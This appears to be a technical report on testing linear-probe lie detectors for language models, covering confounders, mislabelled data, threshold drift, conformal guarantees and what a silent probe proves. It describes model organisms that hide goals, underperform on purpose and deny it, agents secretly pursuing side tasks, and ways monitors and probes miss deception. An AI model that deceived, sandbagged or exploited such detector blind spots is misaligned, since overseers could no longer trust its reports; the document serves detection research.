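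These were small, older models with at most 7 billion parameters. Hallucination also differs from deception in that a model is often unsure of an answer it makes up, but it can lie with complete confidence. A probe can also give a warning before the model has written anything, which output confidence can't. In the two models where this early signal was significantly stronger than later ones, its AUROC was only 0.66 and 0.63.

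### Things that resemble lying

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such confounders by having three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94.

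Every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore paired both kinds of answer with the character's prompt. They also built a test in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]".

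The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe scores the model's reply when someone asks whether it has just lied. The DolusChat probe was trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
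| Apollo method | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A value near zero means the probe ranks obedient false answers as more truthful than disobedient true ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception tended to rank answers backwards elsewhere. One further test made the false answer more probable than the true one, and another gave the character a false belief without telling the model to express it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

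von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted during training. Its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore no surprise. The 0.976 under the characters' prompts is better evidence, and across all three models the probe never fell below 0.900 with either arrangement of prompts.

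There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers were under the character's prompt. None of the three suspected confounders explains that failure.

An instruction to deceive can also leave its own signal in a model's activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that one type of probe detected whether the model had been told to deceive, not whether it did. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no answer, and probes could still tell instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. Such a probe might be useful as an early warning, but if the developer labelled replies as lies because the model was told to lie, the probe's detection rate on those replies would not measure how well it detects lying.

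### What counts as a deceptive case

In von Klinski and colleagues' data, an answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther is labeled a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. They chose this definition because the user receives the same misinformation whether or not the character believes it. Someone who judged the answer by the character's beliefs would label it sincere, and the same probe scores would then produce different error rates.

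Smith and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity the main obstacle to testing deception detectors. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception and that many existing examples have a simpler explanation.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One clue is what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor did not catch this. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of wording. To find out, researchers would have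 to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changed. A probe might detect planned deception even if it missed a habit of this kind.

Other examples may be role-play, in which saying something false isn't deception. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but wrote its reply like fiction, with lines such as "I snap to attention". When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI researchers. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking about a prompt's realism may itself lead the model to treat the prompt as fiction.

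A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure and label a changed answer a lie. This assumes that the model's belief stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen, and only convincing contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks reliably made it stop. It did not insist in this way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

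Testing for lies instead of deception avoids the question of intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure is removed, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. They trained their probes mainly on the first kind, because anyone can check such a label by reading the conversation. Using Claude Fable 5 as the standard, they estimated that only 0.74% of these labels were wrong. This figure measures how consistently they applied their definition, not what the model believed. The second kind of evidence is open to the objection that prompts can change beliefs.

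### Model organisms with verified beliefs

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a known bad behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Even without such training, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

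Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of seven types on those Qwen models. For example, two types assume that the user has a particular gender and deny knowing it, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English and denies doing so. They made each organism by describing the behaviour in a system prompt, collecting the model's responses, having another model make small corrections, and training the original model on the corrected responses without the system prompt.

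To verify the beliefs, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The models might have been repeating reasoning from their training, so they also gave some models new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly. For instance, a model that translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French has to choose a masculine or feminine adjective for the speaker. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of such tasks on one Qwen model and 78% on the other, compared with 49% for an earlier organism of this type. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

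The researchers compared three detectors on these organisms and on prompted lies. The "unrelated questions" detector uses only the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 irrelevant questions, and none of its activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
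| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, set on everyday requests, was wrong for these conversations. Its balanced accuracy was also 0.50 without fine-tuning, when a system prompt produced the gender behaviour in an ordinary Qwen model. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on that prompted model, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop on the fine-tuned one.

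The language model that judged the organisms' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This overstates how well it detects lies in general, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. The judge would have much less evidence if a model lied without writing about it.

The problem extends beyond the judge to the test set. Researchers need some method of showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so the test set can contain only lies that are already detectable in some way. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that nobody knows how much easier it makes the lies for other detectors to catch. If beliefs that appear in a model's reasoning are also unusually prominent in its activations, the probes' results, though already poor, overstate how well they would detect other lies.

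Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger probes did much better on the same seven types and on an eighth type that they added. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five types, 81% and 83% for the two gender types, and 63% for the mathematics type. They argue that the 63% reflects a problem with the label rather than the probe, because the mathematics organism may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. The AUROC for this type rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

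They may be right, but Cooney and colleagues found the strongest evidence of belief for this type. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the false denials that a monitor of the written reasoning flagged as lies. Part of their evidence comes from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so that part relies on the same source as the probe. If a developer can excuse any missed lie by saying the model didn't believe it was lying, no test can count against the probe.

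### How wrong labels distort the error rates

Suppose a fraction *e* of the cases labelled deceptive are really honest. If the probe raises alarms on these at its usual false-positive rate *f*, and detects a share *d* of the truly deceptive cases, then

observed detection rate = (1 − *e*)*d* + *ef*

If a fifth of the invented probe's 100 conversations labeled deceptive were actually honest, its true detection rate would be (0.80 − 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.8, or 99.75%, and it would have been right not to flag nearly all of the 20 conversations counted as misses. If a tenth were honest, the true rate would be 88.8%.

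A developer who labels conversations according to the model's instructions could realistically get a fifth of the labels wrong. In Jayabahu's game, one Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals did so only 79.7% of the time. If a developer had labelled all of its answers to rivals as lies, 20.3% of those labels would have been wrong.

The formula assumes, though, that the probe flags the mislabelled conversations at the same rate as other honest ones. If the probe reacts to an instruction to deceive, it may flag all 20 of them. Its 80 detections would then include only 60 of the 80 real lies, for a true detection rate of 75%. With 20 wrong labels, the true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

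Published datasets can contain even more errors. Cooney and colleagues examined a set of multiple-choice answers from Llama 3.3 70B in which an answer counted as a lie if it changed under a harmful framing. They asked a model trained without refusals whether it agreed with the answers marked as correct. It disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but spot checks suggested that about a third of the underlying questions had a wrong or ambiguous answer key. A model may also easily change its answer to an ambiguous question without lying.

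If 34% of the lie labels really were wrong, a perfect detector with a 1% false-positive rate would appear to detect only 66% of lies. But in another version of this test, which other researchers generated from the same questions, the checking model flagged only one label as clearly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was right.

Wrong labels can't plausibly explain the Apollo probe's result on the model organisms. A perfect detector with no false alarms would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52 only if 96% of the supposed lies were honest. The high AUROCs that Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained on several of the same types make so many wrong labels very unlikely.

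Deceptive conversations mislabeled as honest make the measured false-positive rate too high, and a few such errors can change it substantially. If five of the invented test's 1,000 "honest" conversations were deceptive, the probe would be expected to flag four of them, which would be counted as false alarms. The true false-positive rate would then be about 0.6% instead of 1%, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.8% to 1.3%. The developer can check for such errors by carefully reading the ten "honest" conversations that the probe flagged.

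To check the labels of the deceptive cases, reviewers have to reread a random sample of all 100, without seeing the probe's scores. If they reread only the 20 misses, any correction makes the probe look better, and wrong labels among the 80 detections remain. For example, if the developer decides that ten of the misses were honest and removes them, the detection rate rises from 80% to 89%.

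## When deployment inputs differ from the validation data

A probe's error rates in deployment can differ from those measured in testing, even if the test conversations were correctly labelled and not used to train the probe. Real users may hold longer conversations than the people or programs that wrote the test, ask about other subjects or use another language. The developer may also update the model. Such a difference between the test data and the deployment data is called a distribution shift.

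A shift in the inputs can cause three failures, and each needs different data to repair. If deceptive conversations become rarer but otherwise look the same, the probe's error rates hold but any probabilities it gives are wrong. The developer can correct them with just an estimate of the new base rate. If all conversations score half a point higher than they did in the test, the probe ranks them as well as before, but more honest ones exceed the threshold. The developer needs honest conversations from deployment to reset it. If deceptive conversations no longer score higher than honest ones, moving the threshold doesn't help, and the developer needs deceptive conversations from deployment even to notice the problem.

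### Correcting a score for the base rate

The number between 0 and 1 that logistic regression gives each case is at best the probability of deception for a case drawn from the training data. If half of the training cases were deceptive, the odds started at 1 to 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the evidence in the activations raised them to 9 to 1. In use, the odds start at the base rate instead. If *q* is the share of deceptive cases in the training data and *r* is the base rate, then

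corrected odds = stated odds × [*r*/(1 − *r*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.9 gives corrected odds of 9 × 1/9,999, or about a 0.09% probability of deception. A conversation would need a score above 0.9999 to be more likely deceptive than honest.

If the training data had contained one deceptive case for every ten honest ones, the same score of 0.9 would mean about a 0.9% chance of deception, because reaching that score from lower starting odds takes ten times stronger evidence. A developer who reports scores as probabilities therefore has to report the training mix too. Some developers weight both classes equally during training, which makes *q* one half whatever the actual mix.

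The correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or the two error rates. It assumes that 0.9 was an accurate probability for the training mix, and that honest and deceptive cases each look as they did in training. If the base rate is wrong, the corrected probability will be off by about the same factor. For example, if 1 conversation in 1,000 is deceptive instead of 1 in 10,000, the 0.09% becomes 0.9%.

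### Calibration error and the rare class

Probability calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, a developer sorts the cases into bins by stated probability. In each bin *b*, the developer compares the average stated probability *c*_b with the share of cases that really are deceptive, *o*_b. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases *n*_b in each bin out of *N* in total:

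calibration error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |*c*_b − *o*_b|

If 1,000 conversations have stated probabilities around 0.9 and only 600 of them are deceptive, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

Calibration error is almost useless on its own when deception is rare. In the invented example, a detector that gave every conversation a zero probability of deception would have a calibration error of 0.0001 but would miss all 100 deceptive conversations.

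*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a real case of this among prompt-injection detectors, which are text classifiers, not probes, that look for instructions hidden in the emails and documents a model reads. Biswas tested the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 on 60 documents with hidden scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. Its calibration error was 0.062 over all the documents, which would usually count as good, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. A detector that gave every document a zero probability of being an attack would have had a similar overall error, 0.072.

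The error of 0.907 on the attacks alone doesn't prove that Prompt-Guard-2 is miscalibrated. Every case in that group is an attack, so the error is the average distance of the stated probability from 1. A detector that gave every document a probability of 7.2%, the overall share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated overall but would have an error of 0.928 on the attacks. The 0.907 does show that Prompt-Guard-2 gave real attacks an average probability of only 9.3%, which can't be seen from the overall error. For a deception probe, the developer should report the average stated probability for deceptive and honest cases separately, next to the overall error.

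A detector can give attacks low probabilities and still catch them if its threshold is low enough. Prompt-Guard-2 still flagged 47 of the 60 attacks because its threshold was only 0.4%. Low thresholds also weaken one of Biswas's main findings. The study's three classifiers gave the attacks they missed an average probability of about 1% or less, which Biswas interprets as missing with near-certainty. But any attack a classifier missed had to have a probability below its threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.4% to 2.8%.

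### Thresholds that lose their false-positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds transfer between sets of harmless prompts. One of their jailbreak detectors was a linear probe, which they trained separately on four small chat models. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. They also set a new threshold on other ToxicChat prompts and compared how many attacks the probe detected at each threshold, averaged over 12 kinds of attack.

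| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On WildChat, another collection of real-user prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave false positive rates between 15.2% and 25.6%. The thresholds were based on only 200 prompts, but chance alone would rarely have raised the rate above about 9%. A more likely reason is that the probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, so it had learned to give similar prompts low scores.

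The new thresholds lowered the false-positive rate on ToxicChat to between about 3% and 5%, but detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Recalibration did not make the probe itself worse; its earlier 95.4% detection rate on Llama-2 had come with four times the intended false alarms. Within the 5% limit, it detected 70.5% of attacks on that model on average. With a 1% limit, it detected between 18.8% and 41.6%, depending on the model. Detection also varied widely by type of attack. On Llama-2 at the 5% limit, the recalibrated probe caught only 0.2% of attacks in which the prompt ends in a string of characters designed to defeat the model's safety training.

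The Apollo deception probe's threshold has a similar weakness. According to *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, the post that presented the probe, the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of chat unrelated to deception. They noticed that the probe fired far less on such chat than on other text, and suspected that it partly detects text related to deception. If so, it would flag honest conversations about fraud, espionage or lying more than 1% of the time.

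A threshold can also become too strict. Biswas used a small language model as a detector and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts. On documents, the detector's false-positive rate was only 0.1%, but it missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that hijack a model's task. Its AUROC on those documents was 0.909, so its scores still separated most attacks from harmless text. An operator who checked only that the false-positive rate stayed below 1% would not have noticed the problem.

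Gao's AgentDojo test shows that a threshold can fail even within one benchmark. The calibration and test cases involved the same agent and type of attack but different user tasks. Gao certified the activation probe's threshold for a 10% false-positive rate, but the probe raised 14 false alarms in 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the expected number of false alarms would have been 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. That probability assumes the cases were independent, and it would be higher if several cases shared a user task and tended to raise false alarms together.

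The same probe's 5% threshold raised no false alarms. Three of the 100 calibration cases scored between the 5% and 10% thresholds, compared with 14 of the 75 test cases. Finding that one threshold works on new data therefore gives little assurance that a slightly lower one will.

If the invented probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4% in deployment, the month's false alarms would increase from about 10,000 to 40,000. Even if the probe still caught 80 of the 100 deceptive conversations, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 0.8% to 0.2%.

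### When deceptive cases no longer score higher

Most deception probes do very well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found AUROCs of at least 0.993 for such probes on nine of ten datasets. But in the same paper, a probe trained in the usual way, on simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark. At that value, honest answers tend to score higher than lies.

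In one example, the researchers asked a model playing a Boeing spokesperson whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, each aimed at a particular kind of deception. The best pair for that part of MASK, about lying under pressure, raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across all ten datasets, the average was 0.689 with the usual instructions, 0.721 with the single best pair and 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset.

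The 0.697 and the 0.797 were calculated with hindsight, because *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* picked those pairs using the same data it tested them on. The best of 16 pairs on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In a separate test on artificial data, the pair written for a given kind of deception did better than the usual instructions in 12 of 16 cases. A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore improve a probe's results somewhat, but by less than the 0.697 and the 0.797 suggest.

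*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. The AUROCs for the largest model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, were as follows:

| Training data | Tested on instructed lies about facts | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies about facts | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
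| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

With an AUROC of 0.147, an alarm would at most thresholds be evidence that the model is honest. Reversing the scores would help on MASK, but the developer can't know to do this without labelled lies from the new setting. The pattern also varies across models. On MASK, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the one trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter version.

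The paper attributes these failures to different kinds of deception having different directions in activation space, not to the choice of layer. But the averages behind that argument don't match the table. For the largest model, the paper gives an average AUROC of 0.602 between different datasets, while the six values in the table average 0.418.

Layer choice mattered in the paper's test of writing styles. On four styles, including slang and sarcasm, a probe trained on neutral examples from the largest model had an average AUROC of 0.485. A probe with four other styles added to its training data scored 0.983, but it also used a different layer. At that layer, the probe without the extra styles already scored 0.921, so most of the gain came with the change of layer. On neutral examples, the probe was nearly perfect at both layers, so a developer who tested only on those examples couldn't have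 known that it would fail on other styles at one of the layers.

### Long inputs and broader training data

The long inputs that Kramár and colleagues tested probably caused both a threshold failure and a ranking failure. When a probe's score is a plain mean over tokens, a short attack barely changes the score of a 900,000-token prompt, and ordinary differences between prompts easily hide the change. A lower threshold might catch some attacks, but it would also flag many harmless prompts.

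| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others. Training it on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The last two designs did nearly as well, although they were trained only on short inputs. So for this shift, the activations still contained the signal, but the older designs lost it when they combined the token scores.

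No design in the study handled every shift. The windowed probe missed 26.3% of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included attacks of that kind.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence that a deception probe can work in unfamiliar settings. They trained probes on a dataset of 28 families of examples, most of them simple and artificial, in which only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning. They then tested the probes on long transcripts of AI agents that had secretly pursued a side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% on one set of agent tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. Performance improved as the researchers drew more examples from every family.

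They also used a scoring method that may help with shifts. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and scored its activations twice, once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes". The final score is the difference between the two, so if an unusual subject or a long transcript raises both equally, the effect cancels out. On the longer set of tasks, honest steps still raised false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about a "hidden side task", so an operator would have to know what to ask about. These results also cover only ranking, so they don't show whether a fixed threshold would transfer.

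Adding examples of an attack that a detector misses can also make the detector worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with ones resembling attacks that end in a string of characters. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell for both the target attacks (from 43.8% to 32.4%) and the others (from 47.2% to 9.5%). A developer who retrains a probe on a newly discovered kind of lie therefore needs to repeat the tests on the old kinds.

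### What an operator can recheck

An operator can recheck the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic without labelling it, because nearly all of it is honest. If *a* is the share of conversations that raise an alarm and *r* is the base rate of deception, the false-positive rate must be between (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) and *a*/(1 − *r*), depending on how much of the deception the probe catches. If 4% of conversations raise an alarm and the operator is confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 is deceptive, the false-positive rate is between 3.9% and just over 4.0%. In the invented example, a thousand conversations should produce about 10 alarms. Forty would be far more than chance would plausibly produce, so an operator would see the problem within hours.

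Raising the threshold until only 1% of recent traffic exceeds it is risky, because a rise in alarms might also mean that the model has begun to deceive more often, perhaps after an update. If the invented probe's error rates had not changed, alarms on 4% of conversations would imply that 3.8% were deceptive. Software that automatically raised the threshold in this way would then suppress most of the correct alarms.

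Someone should therefore read a sample of alarms before anyone changes the threshold. If deception had become that common, about 76% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 0.2% if honest conversations had started to score higher instead. Reading 20 alarms would show which had happened, provided that the reviewers can recognise the deception.

The share of deceptive conversations that the probe misses is much harder to recheck. Measuring it requires conversations known to be deceptive, and the operator can't find these in the traffic without a better detector than the probe. Cooney and colleagues call the lack of examples the central difficulty for lie detection.

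Suppose the operator raises the threshold to restore the 1% false-positive rate, and only 55 of the 100 deceptive test conversations score above it. If deceptive conversations in deployment scored like those in the test set, 0.5% of alarms would now be correct. But honest conversations have already turned out to score differently in deployment, so deceptive ones may too.

An operator can narrow the gap between validation data and deployment inputs by adding known positive cases to realistic inputs. Kramár and colleagues made long attacks by inserting short ones into large collections of code. The developer of a deception probe could similarly take real user requests, instruct the model to lie in its answers, and count how many of those answers the probe flags. This would test whether the probe still catches instructed lies on new subjects and at new lengths, but not whether it catches lies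 the model tells without being instructed to. Model organisms are only a partial substitute for those uninstructed lies.

### Reweighting the test data

If the developer knows how deployment differs from the test, it may be possible to correct the error rates without new labels. Importance weighting counts each test case in proportion to how common cases like it are in use:

weight = share of such cases in deployment / share of such cases in the test

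Suppose that 900 of the invented test's 1,000 honest conversations are short and 100 are long, and that two of the ten false alarms came from short conversations and eight from long ones. The false-positive rates are then 0.2% and 8%. If half of the honest conversations in use are long, each long test conversation gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each short one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted false-positive rate is

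(2 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.1%

So length alone could explain a rise from 1% to about 4%. When many features differ at once, the developer can train a second classifier to tell test conversations from deployed ones and calculate the weights from its output.

The method assumes that the features used for weighting capture everything about the shift that affects the scores. In this example, long honest conversations must raise alarms as often in use as they do in the test. If the long conversations in the test were novels and those in use are legal contracts, the 4.1% figure may be badly wrong. The test must also contain every kind of conversation that occurs in use, because weighting can't make up for a kind that is missing, such as conversations in Turkish.

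Even when both assumptions hold, the corrected rate is less precise than the original 1%. Its standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the original, because it depends mostly on 100 long conversations. Testing the probe on a few thousand honest conversations from deployment would give a better estimate and require neither assumption.

The developer can't reweight the detection rate, where reweighting would be most useful. That would require knowing how lies told in deployment differ from the lies in the test, and ordinary traffic can't reveal this because it consists almost entirely of honest conversations.

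### What conformal methods assume

Conformal methods turn a score into a guarantee about errors by comparing it with the scores of known cases. Suppose *k* of the *m* honest calibration conversations score at least as high as a new one. The new conversation's conformal p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

If a new conversation is honest, the chance that its p-value is 1% or lower is at most 1%. With 1,000 calibration conversations, the probe keeps its false-positive rate within 1% on average by raising an alarm when at most nine of them score at least as high as the new one. A p-value of 1% doesn't mean a 99% chance of deception, because the calculation uses neither deceptive cases nor the base rate of deception.

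The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new honest conversation with any of the calibration conversations would not change the probabilities. Gao points out that a certified threshold needs the stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A shift violates both assumptions, and the method does not detect this.

A weighted version allows for a known shift. Each calibration conversation counts by its importance weight instead of as one case:

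*p* = (*w* + total weight of calibration conversations scoring at least as high) / (*w* + total weight of all calibration conversations)

where *w* is the new conversation's own weight. With the weights above, and a calibration set that also has 900 short conversations and 100 long ones, a new long conversation can raise an alarm at the 1% level only if at most one long calibration conversation scores as high, or at most nine short ones. The threshold for long conversations therefore depends on a couple of extreme scores, and the guarantee is exact only if the weights are.

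Developers can apply the same methods to deceptive cases to limit the miss rate. With 100 deceptive calibration conversations, a threshold just below the tenth-lowest score would miss on average at most 10/101 (9.9%) of new deceptive conversations, if the new ones were exchangeable with the 100. Nobody has the data to check exchangeability for lies that a model tells unprompted in deployment.

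## What it shows when a probe stays silent

An auditor who hopes to clear a model will mostly be looking at conversations that raised no alarm. The invented probe is silent on 20% of deceptive conversations, its miss rate, and on 99% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.20 / 0.99 = 0.20

so silence is about a fifth as probable if the model is deceiving as it is if the model is honest.

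Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model is deceptive (the prior), or odds of 1 to 9, and holds one conversation in which a deceptive model would certainly deceive. If the probe stays silent, the odds are multiplied by 0.20, which lowers the probability to 2.2%. The developer tested few deceptive cases, so this estimate has a range of 1.4% to 3.2%. An alarm would have raised the probability to 90%.

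The false-positive rate hardly affects the ratio, which stays at 0.20 when that rate doubles to 2%. The miss rate affects it much more. A stricter threshold makes alarms more credible but raises the miss rate, so silence becomes less informative. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, silence from Zhang and colleagues' probe for false task reports has a ratio of about 0.82 and lowers a 10% prior only to 8.3%. At 2% false positives, the ratio is 0.44. They set these rates per turn of conversation, so silence over a whole run with several turns is a little less informative. An auditor who has time to read every alarm should therefore choose a laxer threshold than an operator who screens a million conversations.

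Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how many lies their most complex probe detected in eight models that deny a hidden goal, with false positives limited to 2%. The median was 40%, but the range was very wide:

| Hidden behaviour | Lies detected | Likelihood ratio of silence | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to one cloud provider | 94% | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| Dodges requests that could harm animals | 50% | 0.51 | 5.4% |
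| Assumes the user is male | 25% | 0.77 | 7.8% |
| Promotes itself over rival models | 17% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| Underperforms at mathematics in English | 5% | 0.97 | 9.7% |

The AUROC for the self-promoting model was 0.90, yet silence about its goal means very little.

### A probe that may be blind

An auditor doesn't know which row of such a table applies, or whether the model's deception, if there is any, resembles anything in it. A probe is blind to a kind of deception if it raises alarms on that kind no more often than on honest conversations. Silence from a blind probe has a likelihood ratio of 1.

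It is realistically possible that a probe stays silent because it can't detect a model's deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a behaviour can be regular without having a common internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without having any internal feature for them, because each move comes out of a fresh search. If deception works like this in some models, a probe has no shared signal to find. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether probes generalise from simple lies to strategic deception, but they don't claim that probes will fail to do so.

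If the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the probe is blind to the deception at issue, the ratio becomes an average of the two cases:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60

The 10% prior then falls only to 6.3%.

It is tempting to ask more questions and multiply the ratios. Ten silences at 0.60 each would give 0.006 and lower the probability to 0.07%. This is the main mistake to avoid with silent probes. If the probe is blind in the first conversation, it is blind in the other nine as well, so the ten silences are not independent evidence. The correct ratio after *n* silences, with a probability *β* of blindness, is

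*β* + (1 − *β*) × 0.20ⁿ

which can never fall below *β*.

| Silent conversations | Probability of deception if the probe is certainly valid | Probability with an even chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 5.3% |
| 10 | about 0.000001% | 5.3% |

The last column stops falling because each silence also makes blindness more likely. If the model is deceptive, the probability that the probe is blind to the deception rises from 50% to 83% after one silence and to 96% after two. To get the probability of deception below 1%, the auditor would first need evidence other than silent conversations that the chance of blindness is below about 9%.

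A second detector that uses a different method might lower the probability further. If it has its own, independent 50% chance of blindness, the lowest possible ratio is 0.25 and the probability can fall to 2.7%. A second probe trained on the same lies and the same activations as the first would help far less, because it would probably have much the same blind spots.

### Whether the model had a chance to deceive

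The examples so far assumed that a deceptive model would deceive in the conversation being examined. Suppose instead that it deceives in only 1 of 1,000 conversations and the auditor examines 300 at random. The sample then has a 74% chance of containing no deception. Even if reviewers judge every alarm correctly, they would find nothing in 79% of audits of this model, compared with every audit of an honest one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.79, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the model is deceptive from 10% to only 8.0%, or to 9.0% if there is an even chance that the probe is blind. With a valid probe, finding nothing in about 2,000 random conversations would be as informative as finding nothing in one conversation where a deceptive model was sure to deceive.

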